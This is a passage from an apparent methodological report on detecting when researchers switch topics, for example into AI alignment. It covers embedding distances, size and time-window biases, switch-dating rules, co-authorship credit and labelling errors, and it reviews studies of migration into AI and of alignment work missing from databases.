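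Distance to the nearest work avoids that problem but is very sensitive to errors in author profiles. If a database has added a namesake's alignment paper to Wei Zhang's robotics papers, Zhang's first real alignment paper will have a close neighbour and the switch may not show up, whereas the averages would barely change. This measure is also the most affected by differences between models in where they place individual papers. In Yoo's tests, even the closest paper shared a research agenda with the query paper only 36–44% of the time.

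Distance to the nearest earlier work is the best measure for finding someone's first work on alignment, if their profile is clean. Comparing average positions over several works is better for deciding whether most of their research has changed topic.

### Unequal numbers of works

Averages over few works are less certain than averages over many, and this uncertainty makes distances too large. Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces*, explain why. If someone's measured position differs from their true position by chance, the error can go in any direction, but squaring the differences makes every error count as extra distance. On average,

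measured squared distance = true squared distance + variance of the difference

where the last term adds up the variances for all the numbers in the embedding.

If a researcher's works vary around one unchanging average, with a total variance of V, the true distance between earlier and new work is 0. With 20 earlier works and one new one, however, the expected squared distance between the two sample averages is V(1/20 + 1) = 1.05V. With 20 earlier works and ten new ones, it is V(1/20 + 1/10) = 0.15V. The researcher would therefore seem to change topic much more in a year with one paper than in a year with ten, even though the average stayed the same in both.

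Collecting more data does not necessarily make it fair to compare distances when group sizes differ. Green and colleagues divided tweets into groups at random, so the true distance between the groups was 0. A 90% to 10% split gave a larger measured distance than an even split, and the ratio of the two distances stayed about the same as the total number of tweets grew.

Their correction is to estimate the variance and subtract it. This works for squared straight-line distance, and it greatly reduces but doesn't remove the error in cosine similarity. The corrected value can be negative, which one can treat as no detectable move. But estimating the variance requires at least two works in each period, and many researchers in a new field have only one.

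Another remedy is size matching, which compares equal numbers of earlier and new papers. If a researcher has 20 earlier papers and three new ones, the analyst draws three of the earlier papers at random, compares them with the three new ones, and repeats this many times. However, the size of the sets still differs between researchers, from one paper per set for someone with one new paper to ten per set for someone with ten.

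This can make a large difference. Suppose a researcher never changes topic and any two of their works have a cosine similarity of c. If one averages n works on each side before comparing them, the expected similarity is roughly

nc / (1 + (n − 1)c)

With c = 0.4, the similarity is 0.40 for one paper a year, 0.57 for two, 0.77 for five and 0.87 for ten. Researchers who published more would seem to stay much closer to their old topics for that reason alone. Drawing one paper from each side removes this effect. With enough draws, the average similarity matches the average over all pairs.

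### Choosing a time window

The distance also depends on how many years of earlier work are included. If a researcher returns to alignment after ten years away, their new work may be very close to something from earlier in their career, but a comparison with only the last five years would make alignment look like a new topic for them. Both comparisons are useful, but only the one covering the whole career can distinguish a researcher returning to alignment from one starting on it.

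When new papers are compared with a researcher's whole career, the measured distance falls slowly after a switch. If someone with ten papers on robots moves to an entirely different subject and writes two papers a year, the distance between their new papers and the average position of all their earlier work is 1 in the first year, 0.80 in the second and still 0.29 in the sixth. A three-year window, like the one Hill and colleagues used for references, shortens this decline.

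Smoothing can make a switch appear later than it happened. *Mapping Research Trajectories* (Schäfermeier, Stumme and Hanika, 2022) followed about 1,000 machine-learning researchers and replaced each year's average position with the average over that year and the two before it, because publication delays make a single year a poor guide to what someone is working on. If a person moves completely from one topic to another in 2022, the smoothed position is a third of the way there that year and doesn't pass the halfway point until 2023.

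### Changes of method and changes of vocabulary

Embeddings combine everything in an abstract, including the question, the method and the results. A roboticist who still studies how robots grasp objects but replaces hand-written rules with a neural network may therefore appear to have changed topic. Whether that should count as a change depends on the study.

Embeddings can also place papers from different research programmes close together. One of Yoo's examples is a paper that studies a type of young star in ultraviolet light. Its ten nearest neighbours were all about the same type of star, but nine belonged to other research programmes, including work with X-rays and infrared light. An astronomer who moved between those programmes might appear not to have moved.

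*FLeW* might help distinguish the two kinds of change, because it computes separate embeddings for a paper's background, method and results. If two papers had distant method embeddings but close background embeddings, that would suggest that only the method had changed. This relies on abstracts that describe all three. SPECTER2 did slightly better than *FLeW* at recommending citations in several fields, most of them closer to the humanities, such as philosophy. Some conceptual work on alignment probably has abstracts as loosely structured as those in these fields.

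A field's vocabulary also changes over time. When dialogue systems researchers started writing about large language models, someone still studying the same question would probably have adopted the new words too. The embeddings of their work would then shift along with everyone else's.

In *Trajectories of Change*, Schlattmann and Vogl (2025) compare one physicist's paper with the rest of the field by estimating how densely the field's other papers surround it in successive two-year periods. The paper stays fixed, so a rise in density means the field has moved towards it.

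One could correct an individual's distance by subtracting how far people move when they stay on the same narrow subject. Suppose Zhang's work moves by 0.15 between 2021 and 2023, while the work of roboticists who stayed in robot learning moves by 0.10. Only the extra 0.05 is evidence of a switch. The study would have to identify the people who stayed from something other than embeddings, such as their references. If it chose them because their embeddings had moved little, the correction would be too small.

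### Missing abstracts and raw scores

Many older works in OpenAlex lack abstracts, so a study might embed early works from titles alone and later works from titles and abstracts. Treny Ortega found that removing the abstracts replaced an average of 70.7% of a paper's 25 nearest neighbours, slightly more than switching to a different model did (68.8%). Removing the title and keeping the abstract replaced only 22.1%.

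A researcher could therefore appear to change topic in the year their records start to include abstracts. A simple check is to embed every work from its title alone, which makes the two periods comparable, and see whether the change remains.

Raw similarity scores are also hard to interpret. In a literature search described in *An Artificial Intelligence Driven Semantic Similarity-Based Pipeline for Rapid Literature* (2025), cosine similarities ranged from 0.756 to 0.945 with SPECTER2 and from 0.070 to 0.804 with MiniLM, a small general-purpose model. A similarity of 0.8 was therefore near the bottom of SPECTER2's range and at the top of MiniLM's.

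One cause of such bunching is a large component that all the embeddings share. Two unrelated works with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. If the model adds the same third number to both, making them (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), the similarity rises to 0.8. Subtracting the average embedding of a large collection of papers from each embedding removes most of the shared component.

Subtracting the average position can change which group looks more varied. Treny Ortega compared how widely the papers in each discipline were spread, for all 325 pairs of disciplines. For 80.6% of the pairs, at least two models consistently ranked the two disciplines in opposite orders. After subtracting the average position, that fell to 46.5%. Also ignoring differences of 5% or less left only 11 such pairs. A ranking of researchers by how far they moved would probably be just as unreliable where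 the differences are small.

A distance is more informative as a percentile than as a raw number. If a report says that Zhang's new and old work are further apart than 90% of random pairs of robotics papers, a reader can understand that without knowing anything about the model.

### Distances on two-dimensional maps

Maps of research usually reduce the hundreds of numbers representing each paper to two coordinates. Zhang, Liu and Xia (2023), in *Scientists' bounded mobility on the epistemic landscape*, made such a map of 4.4 million computer-science papers using UMAP, a method designed to keep similar papers close together. They then measured the distance between each scientist's consecutive papers on the two-dimensional map.

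A two-dimensional map can't preserve all the distances between topics. Four topics that are all equally far apart would need three dimensions. If a flat map places them in a square, a move along the diagonal looks 41% longer than a move along a side. With hundreds of topics, the distortion is harder to predict.

Zhang, Liu and Xia found that most jumps were short and that scientists stayed within a small part of the map. Real careers covered a much smaller area than careers whose papers had been randomly replaced. This finding is fairly reliable because both sets of careers were on the same map. The exact distribution of jump lengths is less certain, since it could partly reflect how UMAP spaces out the papers.

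Schäfermeier and colleagues also used a method called t-SNE to make a two-dimensional map, which they acknowledge loses detail about topics. Distances can instead be measured in the 22-topic space that their trajectories occupy before this step. Distances between embeddings should likewise be calculated from the full lists of numbers, with the map used only to display them.

### Persistence among machine-learning researchers

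*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, by Honglin Bao, Beichen Lu and Kai Li, uses SPECTER2 to study how machine-learning researchers responded to the rise of deep learning. The October 2026 version follows 5,359 people who published at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012, and covers their papers at those conferences from 2003 to 2022. It treats 2013 as the first year of the deep-learning era because AlexNet, the image-recognition network that convinced many researchers of deep learning's potential, appeared in December 2012.

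For each active year, Bao, Lu and Li compared a researcher's new papers with all of that person's earlier papers at the two conferences. They used 1,000 random samples to match the sizes of the two sets, and averaged the similarities. They call the result persistence and put it on a scale from 0 to 100.

Mean persistence was about 41, which the paper describes as low. The paper gives no formula for the scale, but 41 would be a surprisingly low average for cosine similarity multiplied by 100, because SPECTER2's similarities were high in the literature search. The number is useful for comparing researchers and years within the study, but it doesn't mean that 41% of a typical researcher's work stayed on old topics.

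A change of method counts as a move in this study. A researcher who applies deep learning to a problem they previously studied in other ways will have lower persistence. That suits a study of deep learning, but it means the results describe changes of approach as well as changes of subject.

Bao, Lu and Li then used a regression that compares each researcher with the same researcher in other years. It adjusted for the calendar year, the researcher's results in the previous year, and the number, status and familiarity of their co-authors. They measured impact by ranking each paper from 0 to 100 by citations among papers from the same conference and year, then averaging the ranks.

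Before 2013, persistence had no clear association with impact. From 2013 on, a ten-point increase in persistence was associated with 1.77 points lower impact (standard error 0.52) and about 0.28 more papers a year. The association with impact was close to zero until 2015 and reached about −2.8 points by 2022. Other differences between researchers and years matter far more, because the model explains only about 3% of the variation in impact that remains after allowing for each author's and each year's average.

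The authors checked their measure in two ways. First, they compared new papers only with those from the previous five years, which gave results that had a correlation of 0.87 with the original measure. They prefer to use the whole career because a five-year window doesn't distinguish someone who left a topic fifteen years ago from someone who never worked on it. Second, they replaced SPECTER2 with an LDA model of 30 topics and compared the topic shares of each year's papers with those of all earlier papers, without size matching.

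| Measure of persistence | Change in impact | Change in papers per year |
|---|---|---|
| SPECTER2, all earlier papers | About −2.7 | Not given on this scale |
| SPECTER2, previous five years | −2.27 | +0.249 |
| 30-topic model | −2.59 | +0.083 |

The table shows the change for a one-standard-deviation increase in persistence, which makes the measures comparable. The result for impact is nearly the same across measures, but the result for output is three times as large with the five-year SPECTER2 measure as with the topic model.

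Size matching may explain part of this association. If Bao, Lu and Li averaged the embeddings in each sample before comparing them, people who published more papers in a year would have got higher persistence scores automatically. Consistent with this, author-years with persistence above 75 made up 3.9% of the total after 2012 but produced 15.5% of the papers. Productive researchers may really stay closer to their old topics. Repeating the analysis with one paper from each sample would show how much of the association remains. The topic model doesn't settle the question, because topic shares from several papers are also less affected by chance than those from one.

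The impact result is less vulnerable to this problem, because publishing more papers doesn't automatically lower their average rank. The association shrank by about a fifth when papers were ranked only against others on the same topic from the same year, so old topics going out of fashion doesn't fully explain it. But in a simpler comparison of 926 matched pairs of researchers, the more persistent researchers' impact was only about one point lower, which could easily be chance.

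Restricting the data to ICML and NeurIPS keeps the standard of publication roughly constant but leaves out much of what people worked on. Measuring persistence requires an earlier paper at one of the two conferences, and only about half of the 5,359 researchers enter the main regressions. A researcher who moved to a computer-vision conference drops out of the data. The number of people observed fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015.

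Bao, Lu and Li tested whether these departures could have produced their result. Researchers with high persistence before 2013 were no more or less likely to leave, after adjusting for their earlier output and impact. Bao, Lu and Li found that the association would be slightly stronger if those who left had kept their earlier level of impact. It would disappear if everyone who left had fallen to zero impact, but they consider that unrealistic. Adding papers from ICLR, the conference closest to deep learning, reduced the association from −1.77 to −1.54 points. They also searched arXiv for 40 of the people who left, but gave up because two-thirds of the searches returned at least three different researchers.

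Missing venues would be a bigger problem in a study of alignment. If all of Wei Zhang's conference papers had appeared at ICML or NeurIPS, the same method would compare the robot-learning papers of 2019–2021 directly with the interpretability paper of 2024. It would detect a large move, but two years late, and would miss the work on reward hacking.

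## Deciding when a researcher has changed topic

A topic label or a distance describes one work, or at most one year's works. To date a change of topic, a study has to choose the length of the periods it compares, summarise the works in each period, and decide how much difference counts as a change.

### Summarising each period

One year is the natural period to use when the date of a switch matters. Longer periods contain more works, which makes a researcher's position in each period steadier, but they date the switch less precisely. *Beyond coauthorship* uses five-year periods, so someone who changed topic in the third year of one would get a position between the two topics, where they may never have worked.

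The simplest way to summarize a researcher's year is to use its most common topic label, but this requires a rule for ties. To find out who moved into AI, Lu and colleagues label a year AI or non-AI depending on which kind of paper is more common, so a year with equal numbers gets no label. Those may well be the years when people are changing topic. If someone wrote two systems papers in 2020, one systems paper and one AI paper in 2021, and two AI papers in 2022, this method would date the switch to 2022, although the AI work began in 2021.

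A single label also fits many people badly. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* scores each author from 0 (only ethics keywords) to 1 (only safety keywords). Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in its data, 51% scored in between. Some of them had probably used just one keyword from the other field, but others must have divided their work fairly evenly, and a single paper could change their most common label.

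### Rules for a switch

The most permissive rule counts a switch whenever a researcher's topic label changes from one active year to the next. It is easy to apply, but in a year with only one or two papers, a single unusual paper can produce a switch.

A study that uses distances needs a threshold. One way to set it is to measure how far the work of people whose CVs show they stayed on one subject moves from year to year, and use the 95th percentile of those distances. This means 5% of their yearly comparisons exceed the threshold. Ten active years give nine comparisons, so if the comparisons are independent, someone who never changed topic has a 37% chance of exceeding the threshold at least once. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a threshold at about the 99.4th percentile, which would miss many moderate moves.

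Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration and topic switches in science*, count a researcher's first paper on a topic as a switch. They divide time into two successive windows. They use the first to identify who already works on the topic and who has collaborated with them, and the second to identify which of those collaborators publish on it for the first time. This rule detects entry into a topic, which is enough for many questions about alignment, but it doesn't detect whether the person stopped working on an earlier topic.

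Whether a paper counts as a researcher's first on a topic depends on which earlier papers it is compared with. In *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023) call a paper exploratory if at least one of its research areas is missing from the author's previous five papers. If a physicist writes six papers on lasers, six on acoustics and then another on lasers, the last one counts as exploratory, but it wouldn't if it were compared with all the earlier papers. Yang and colleagues tried comparisons with the previous 1 to 15 papers, the previous 1 to 15 years, and everything earlier.

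They also measure how often people explore separately from how far they go, because a count of switches gives a move from acoustics to lasers the same weight as a move from statistics to machine learning. Scientists who often took up new topics close to their old ones later received up to 19% more citations per paper than others. Identifying this group required measuring both frequency and distance.

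A stricter rule counts a switch only if the researcher has the new label in two successive active years, and dates the switch to the first of them. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* similarly requires newcomers to natural language processing to have at least three first-author papers on the subject. For the larger of its two groups of newcomers, it dates entry to the year of the first such paper. Rules like these exclude people who tried a subject once, but also people who have only just arrived. If the data end in 2025, for example, the two-year rule cannot confirm any switch made that year.

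The same study classes an author as a migrator if their share of papers at language-processing venues fell by at least 10 percentage points, and as a stayer if it changed by no more than 5. Authors whose share fell by between 5 and 10 points belong to neither group. The same approach would work for topics. Leaving out the doubtful cases makes the two groups easier to compare, but it means the method can't show how many people moved.

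### Two rules applied to Wei Zhang

Wei Zhang, an invented researcher, published on robot learning until 2021, on misspecified rewards and reward hacking in 2022 and 2023, and on interpretability in 2024 and 2025. The table's broad topics are robot learning and alignment, and its fine topics split alignment into rewards and interpretability.

| Record | Topics | Any change of label | New label in two successive active years |
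|---|---|---|---|
| All ten works | Broad | 2022 | 2022 |
| All ten works | Fine | 2022 and 2024 | 2022 and 2024 |
| Papers only | Broad | 2023 | 2023 |
| Papers only | Fine | 2023 and 2024 | 2024 |

The two rules agree except in the last row. Without the forum posts, Zhang has only one active year on rewards, so the stricter rule does not count it. That rule detects only one move, directly from robots to interpretability, two years after Zhang took up alignment. A strict rule is therefore riskier when the records have gaps.

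Giving an interval would avoid some of this false precision. The papers-only index shows a robot-learning paper in 2021 and a reward-hacking paper in 2023, so the change came after the 2021 paper and no later than 2023, and dating it to 2023 is wrong.

Another check is to run the same rule on more than one measure. Schlattmann and Vogl compared two measures for each physicist: the language of the works they cited, and which authors they cited together. Although both measures came from the same reference lists, they often placed the same physicist differently in relation to the field. A switch that appears in only one measure may be real, but it needs other support, such as a CV.

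### Path length and net displacement

A study can also describe the whole line of positions without choosing a date. If p₁, p₂, … pₖ are a researcher's positions in successive periods, then

path length L = ‖p₂ − p₁‖ + ‖p₃ − p₂‖ + … + ‖pₖ − pₖ₋₁‖

net displacement D = ‖pₖ − p₁‖

ratio η = D/L

The ratio η of net displacement D to path length L is 1 if the researcher moved in a straight line and 0 if they ended where they began. *Beyond coauthorship* uses these three measures to sort careers in transportation research into four classes. Stayers have a path shorter than 15 units on the paper's two-dimensional map. Among the others, drifters have a ratio of at least 0.60. Those with a lower ratio are returners if their net displacement is below 15 units and switchers if it is 15 or more.

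The next table applies these definitions to invented careers that move along a single line.

| Positions in four periods | L | D | η | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 1, 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | Stayer |
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | Drifter |
| 0, 0, 30, 30 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | Drifter |
| 0, 30, 0, 0 | 60 | 0 | 0.00 | Returner |
| 0, 50, 30, 30 | 70 | 30 | 0.43 | Switcher |

Under the study's definitions, the person in the third row is a drifter, although most people would call that person's one clean change of topic a switch. The study defines a switcher as someone who changed direction on the way to a new position. Its example is Gary Davis, who moved from freeway operations in the 1980s to highway safety by the mid-1990s and stayed there. His path is 67.8 units long, and his net displacement is 24 units.

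This method works poorly for short careers. Of the 8,589 authors with positions in at least two periods, 5,052 had exactly two. Two positions make a single straight segment, so the ratio is always 1 and these authors can't be classed as returners or switchers. The main results therefore cover the 3,537 authors with three or more periods, of whom 53.3% were stayers, 21.1% drifters, 18.5% returners and 7.2% switchers. Zhang, whose works run from 2019 to 2025, would not be among them.

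Measurement error makes long careers harder to classify, because it lengthens the path in every period but affects the net displacement only at the two ends. Suppose a researcher never changes topic, but errors move their measured position by an average of 4 units between periods. With three periods, the path is about 8 units and the researcher is classified as a stayer. With five periods, the path is about 16 units but the net displacement is still about 4, so the same researcher is classified as a returner. In the real data, the median returner had been publishing for 25 years and the median stayer for 15. Some of that difference is surely genuine, since leaving a subject and coming back takes time.

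One period can also decide a researcher's class. Hani Mahmassani is the study's example of a returner because of his work in the early 1990s on information systems for drivers, while all his other periods lie close together. A quarter of the returners and switchers have ratios between 0.42 and the cutoff of 0.60, although the study describes the four classes as robust to small changes in the cutoffs.

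### Credit for co-authored work

Most papers have several authors, and they may not all have changed topic. A study can count a paper as one work for each author (full credit), count it as 1/n of a work for each of its n authors (fractional credit), or count only papers on which the researcher is first or last author. In many fields, the first position indicates the main contributor and the last indicates the senior researcher.

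Suppose Zhang's former colleagues published three more robot-learning papers in 2022, each with Zhang as one of five authors. With full credit, Zhang has three works on robot learning that year and the two forum posts on alignment, so the most common label is robot learning and the switch moves to 2023. With fractional credit, the three papers count as 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 works and the posts count as 2, so the switch stays in 2022. Fractional credit seems right here because Zhang was probably finishing old commitments.

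Splitting credit equally among authors works badly for large projects. If Zhang had spent all of 2022 on an alignment report with 200 authors, the report would count as 0.005 of a work, and even a small share of one robotics paper would outweigh it.

*The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* shows how much the choice of which papers to count can matter. Keeping only papers on which the researcher was first or last author reduced its author–paper records from 90,400 to 54,257. On all papers, the average share that established language researchers published at general machine-learning venues rose by 8.6 percentage points between 2015–2020 and 2021–2026. On first- and last-author papers, it rose by 5.6 points, about a third less.

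Discarding middle authorships can miss a researcher's first alignment paper. People often enter a subject through their collaborators, so they may have played a minor part in that paper. Venturini and colleagues studied twenty topics in physics, computer science, and biology and medicine. Researchers who had worked with at least one person active on a topic were much more likely to publish on it later, and further contacts raised the chance again. The more productive the active colleague was, the more likely their co-authors were to write a first paper on the topic with them.

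Part of that pattern may come from the data. Venturini and colleagues took author identities from OpenAlex, which is more likely to split someone's profile if they take up a new topic with entirely new colleagues. When this happens, that person isn't counted among those who switched without a contact. People already curious about a topic may also seek out collaborators who work on it, as Venturini and colleagues acknowledge.

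Giving every author full credit for a paper is probably the best way to date a researcher's first involvement with a subject. A later work as first, last or only author would confirm that the subject had become a focus of their own work. Author order is less useful in mathematical subjects, where authors are often listed alphabetically.

### How wrong labels create switches

If each active year has a probability e of a wrong label, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong label in n years is

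1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each year's topic label is wrong with probability e = 0.05, independently of the other years, a researcher with ten active years has a 40% chance of at least one wrong label. If there are two possible labels and the researcher never changed topic, the labels of any two neighbouring years differ with probability 2e(1 − e), or 9.5%. Ten years contain nine such pairs, so this researcher will have 9 × 0.095 = 0.86 false changes on average. A single wrong year in the middle of a career creates two false changes, one away from the real topic and one back.

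These errors can easily outnumber the real topic changes. If 100 of 1,000 researchers with ten active years each really changed topic, about 360 of the other 900 will have at least one wrong label and so appear to have changed too. Even if all 100 real changes are detected, about 360 of the 460 researchers who appear to have changed topic (78%) did not.

Requiring two successive active years on the new topic reduces the false movers among the 900 who stayed from 360 to about 19, because each has only about a 2% chance of getting two wrong labels in a row. The rule also dates some real switches too late and misses others. Someone who worked on alignment for one year and then left is recorded as having made no switch. If the second year on a new topic gets the wrong label, the count starts again and the switch is dated two years late. The date is right only if the last year on the old topic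 and the first two on the new one all have correct labels, which happens about 86% of the time.

The 2% figure assumes that errors are independent, and they probably aren't. A researcher's papers resemble one another, so a classifier that mislabels one may well mislabel the next. Suppose 5% of years still have wrong labels, but half of the wrong years are followed by another wrong year. The chance of at least one wrong label in ten years then falls from 40% to about 25%, but the chance of two in a row rises from 2% to about 12%. A study should estimate how much errors cluster by hand-checking a sample of whole careers, since a sample of unrelated papers can't show whether errors cluster within one person's work.

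Labeling errors also affect people who publish few papers more than those who publish many. If 10% of papers have the wrong one of two labels, a year with one paper has a 10% chance of being mislabeled, but a year with three has only a 2.8% chance, because at least two of the papers must be wrong. Over ten years, the chance of at least one mislabeled year is 65% for someone who publishes one paper a year and 25% for someone who publishes three. Author profiles that merge two people also add false switches, and no rule about labels can remove these if the other person's papers continue for years.

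### When the topic is rare

Studies of alignment often ask only whether a paper belongs to the subject. The answer is less reliable when few papers do. A classifier's sensitivity s is the share of safety papers that it finds, and its specificity c is the share of other papers that it correctly rejects. If r is the true share of safety papers, then the classifier's precision is

precision = s × r / (s × r + (1 − c)(1 − r))

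In Silva's conference data, the share of safety papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. The table shows how a hypothetical classifier with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity would label 10,000 papers from 2020 and 10,000 from 2025.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 50 | 640 |
| Safety papers found | 40 | 512 |
| Other papers wrongly included | 199 | 187 |
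| Precision | 17% | 73% |

The classifier is equally good in both years, but in 2020 five out of six papers it labels as safety papers are not about safety. It would also make the field's growth look much slower, because the measured share would rise roughly threefold, from 2.4% to 7.0%, when the true share had risen about thirteenfold.

The more papers a researcher has written, the more likely the classifier is to mislabel at least one as a safety paper. For someone with 20 conference papers, none of them on safety, the chance is 33%. If the first paper labelled as safety counts as a switch, a third of such people would wrongly appear to have entered the field. Among those who did enter it after 20 other papers, a third would get a date that is too early. Requiring two papers labelled as safety reduces the 33% to 6%, but if someone has written exactly two safety papers, the classifier would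 find both only 64% of the time.

Silva's own shares come from language models that classified papers by title and abstract. A first pass, designed to include doubtful cases, kept 3,172 possible safety papers, and a second pass with a longer prompt confirmed 2,182. A model from a different developer agreed with the first pass on 98% of papers and with the second on 85%. A human judge then looked only at cases where the models disagreed, so the sensitivity and specificity are unknown. Errors matter most for the 2020 share, because Silva counted only 34 safety papers out of 6,946 that year. If the models wrongly included 0.2% of the other papers, about 14 of the 34 would be errors. The increase to 1,282 safety papers in 2025 is far too large for such errors to explain.

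The definition of safety matters more than these errors. Silva matched the papers to those in *Mind the Gap!*, and only 27% of the matched papers that *Mind the Gap!* classed as safety also met Silva's narrower definition. Most of the rest were about reliability and explanation or about machine learning in general. A researcher who moved from robust image recognition to the control of advanced AI systems would switch into safety under Silva's definition but might already have been a safety researcher under the broader one.

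*The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* shows how precision depends on the mix of papers. Its classifier had a precision of 0.94 at language-processing venues and 0.79 at general machine-learning venues. But the published figures imply that it wrongly accepted roughly 60% of the off-topic papers at the language venues and only about 4% at the machine-learning venues. Precision was still higher at the language venues because so few of their papers were off-topic. Researchers seemed to be moving to the machine-learning venues, so false positives there could exaggerate the migration.

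### Who moved into AI

Lu and colleagues counted 918,862 switches using the most permissive rule, which treats any change in a researcher's yearly label as a switch. About 494,000 of these (53.81%) led into AI.

The 3.7 million authors in Lu and colleagues' data made about one topic switch for every four people, a rate low enough for labelling errors to matter. An author who was active for five years and never changed topic, but had a 3% chance of a wrong label each year, would show 0.23 false changes on average. Lu and colleagues derived their labels from OpenAlex's topics and report no error rate for them.

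Their three labels also split some subjects. "Fuzzy Logic and Control Systems" counts as AI, but "Rough Sets and Fuzzy Logic" counts as theory, so someone who has worked on fuzzy logic for twenty years could appear to move between AI and theory repeatedly. Cryptography is divided between systems and theory, and a topic on encrypting images belongs to AI.

Lu and colleagues fitted a regression to 3.7 million author-years to find out who moved into AI. It estimates the chance that an author's label changes from non-AI to AI, given career length, earlier standing, current output, time in the present field and years without publications. They conclude that those who moved were mostly mid-career and moderately established, and that the chance of moving was highest at "age 31.8".

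This is academic age, the number of years since a person's first publication. Someone who first published at 25 would be nearly 57 at the peak, which is late for the middle of a career. The curve is fairly flat near the top, and the published coefficients imply that the odds after 20 years are about 85% of the maximum. Zeng and colleagues found that physicists switched topics most often around the twentieth year of their careers.

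The regression also holds time in the present field constant. A researcher who has published for thirty years but spent only a few of them in the present field has probably changed label before or published rarely, so the peak may partly reflect people who often change label. Merged profiles would have a similar effect, since a profile that combines several people starts in the year the first of them published and tends to contain more changes of topic.

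Lu and colleagues' claim that moderately established researchers moved most depends on how standing is measured. When they measured it by publications, the chance of moving peaked at the 82nd percentile. They report the same inverted U for citations, but those coefficients put the peak at 1.63 on a scale that ends at 1, so the chance of moving rises with standing across the whole scale.

Three more findings are consistent with real moves, but labelling errors would produce them too. Each extra active year in a field lowered the odds of moving into AI by about 18%. Specialists may be reluctant to leave, or one mislabelled year may make an AI researcher appear to spend a single year outside AI and then return. Researchers were less likely to move in years when they published a lot, which are also the years with the most reliable labels. Each year without publications raised the odds by about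 6%. A gap gives people time to change topic, but it may also separate the work of two people whose profiles were merged. Repeating the regression using only moves that lasted two active years would help separate real moves from errors.

### Chance and net inflow

A large field would receive many of the changes even if the labels were random. Suppose the shares of AI, systems and theory are 50%, 35% and 15%, which are invented but plausible, and each author gets a new random label every year. If pᵢ is the share of field i, the fraction of all changes that end in that field is

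pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (1 − Σ pⱼ²)

For AI this is 0.25/0.605, or 41%. The observed 53.81% is clearly higher, but its distance from 41% is a better measure of AI's attraction than its distance from zero or from one-third.

Net inflow, the number of entries minus the number of exits, is a better measure. If labels are random and each field's share stays constant, entries and exits balance in every field. A wrong label in the middle of a career also cancels out, because it adds one entry and one exit. Lu and colleagues found a net inflow into AI in every year, while systems and theory steadily lost people.

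The 53.81% figure alone shows that more people entered AI than left it over the whole period. Even if all of the other 46.19% of changes were exits from AI, entries would exceed exits by 7.62% of all changes, or about 70,000. The net inflow is larger if some of those other changes were between systems and theory, but it could still be much smaller than the 494,000 that readers might infer from "over half moved into AI".

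Errors that become more common over time don't cancel out. AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. If systems researchers began to use neural networks in their usual work, and OpenAlex gave their papers AI topics, the data would show a net inflow into AI of people who still thought of themselves as systems researchers. Whether they changed topic depends on whether a change of method counts as one.

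Net inflow also leaves out newcomers. Lu and colleagues separately report an "inflow rate" that counts both people who moved from another field and people whose first label is AI. That rate would rise if more doctoral students started in AI, even if no established researcher changed topic.

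## Alignment research that publication databases miss

Publication databases include few of the forum posts and laboratory reports in which alignment researchers often publish. The apparent size of this gap depends heavily on what counts as alignment research.

### The 2022 baseline

The usual baseline is *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022), which collected alignment texts from forums, arXiv, blogs, books, interviews and wikis. By March 2022, the collection included 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers, so the forum supplied 75% of the texts from these two sources. It also included 1,326 articles from blogs and personal websites and 372 papers and reports published outside arXiv.

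The arXiv list was too short, however. It grew out of a 2020 bibliography, and it seemed to show alignment papers declining after 2019 while forum posts kept increasing. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier on SPECTER embeddings of titles and abstracts to find more. The positive examples were the papers on the list, and the negative examples were 1,679 other arXiv papers that the listed papers cited. The team then scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence category and added the 4,621 that scored above 75%. With these papers included, the decline disappeared and the forum's share fell to 29%.

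| arXiv papers included | Number of papers | Forum posts | Forum's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 707 | 2,138 | 75% |
| List plus half of the classifier's additions | 3,018 | 2,138 | 41% |
| List plus all of the additions | 5,328 | 2,138 | 29% |

The middle row is hypothetical, but some of the additions are surely wrong. The classifier's AUC was 0.75, meaning it gave a random alignment paper a higher score than a random cited paper 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most papers in the artificial intelligence category have nothing to do with alignment, so even a low false-positive rate could add many of them. Kirchner and colleagues chose the cutoff after looking at the scores of forum posts and reading some of the papers, but they don't report what share of the 4,621 are about alignment.

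Even the original list defined alignment fairly broadly. Its papers on AI agents include many by Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, who are best known for robot learning. By that definition, some early robotics papers by Wei Zhang, the invented researcher with ten works, might already count as alignment, in which case even a complete record would not show Zhang's switch.

The forum's total also overstates the amount of missing research. Kirchner and colleagues excluded event notices but kept other kinds of post, and they point out that people often use the forum to announce or repost work from elsewhere. A database that holds an arXiv paper misses very little by leaving out the post that announces it. The share of research found only on the forum was therefore below 75% on the narrow definition and below 29% on the wide one.

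### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of posts and papers since. The 1,282 safety papers Silva counted for 2025 alone outnumber the papers on Kirchner and colleagues' original arXiv list for all years. The forum's share has probably fallen, unless posts have multiplied as quickly as papers. The two counts define their papers differently, so the comparison is rough.

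Other recent studies leave the forums out. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews only peer-reviewed research, and so excludes arXiv preprints as well as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. It acknowledges that a comprehensive analysis would examine the forums' content in detail.

Laboratory websites have had more attention. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, studied generative AI research by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. OpenAlex omits papers that companies publish only on their own sites, so the team added research papers and posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. After dividing credit among each paper's authors, they counted the equivalent of 62 works from Anthropic and 64 from OpenAI. They did not collect material from Meta's website and left out an existing collection of material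 from Google DeepMind's, so their data probably still lack some work from both companies.

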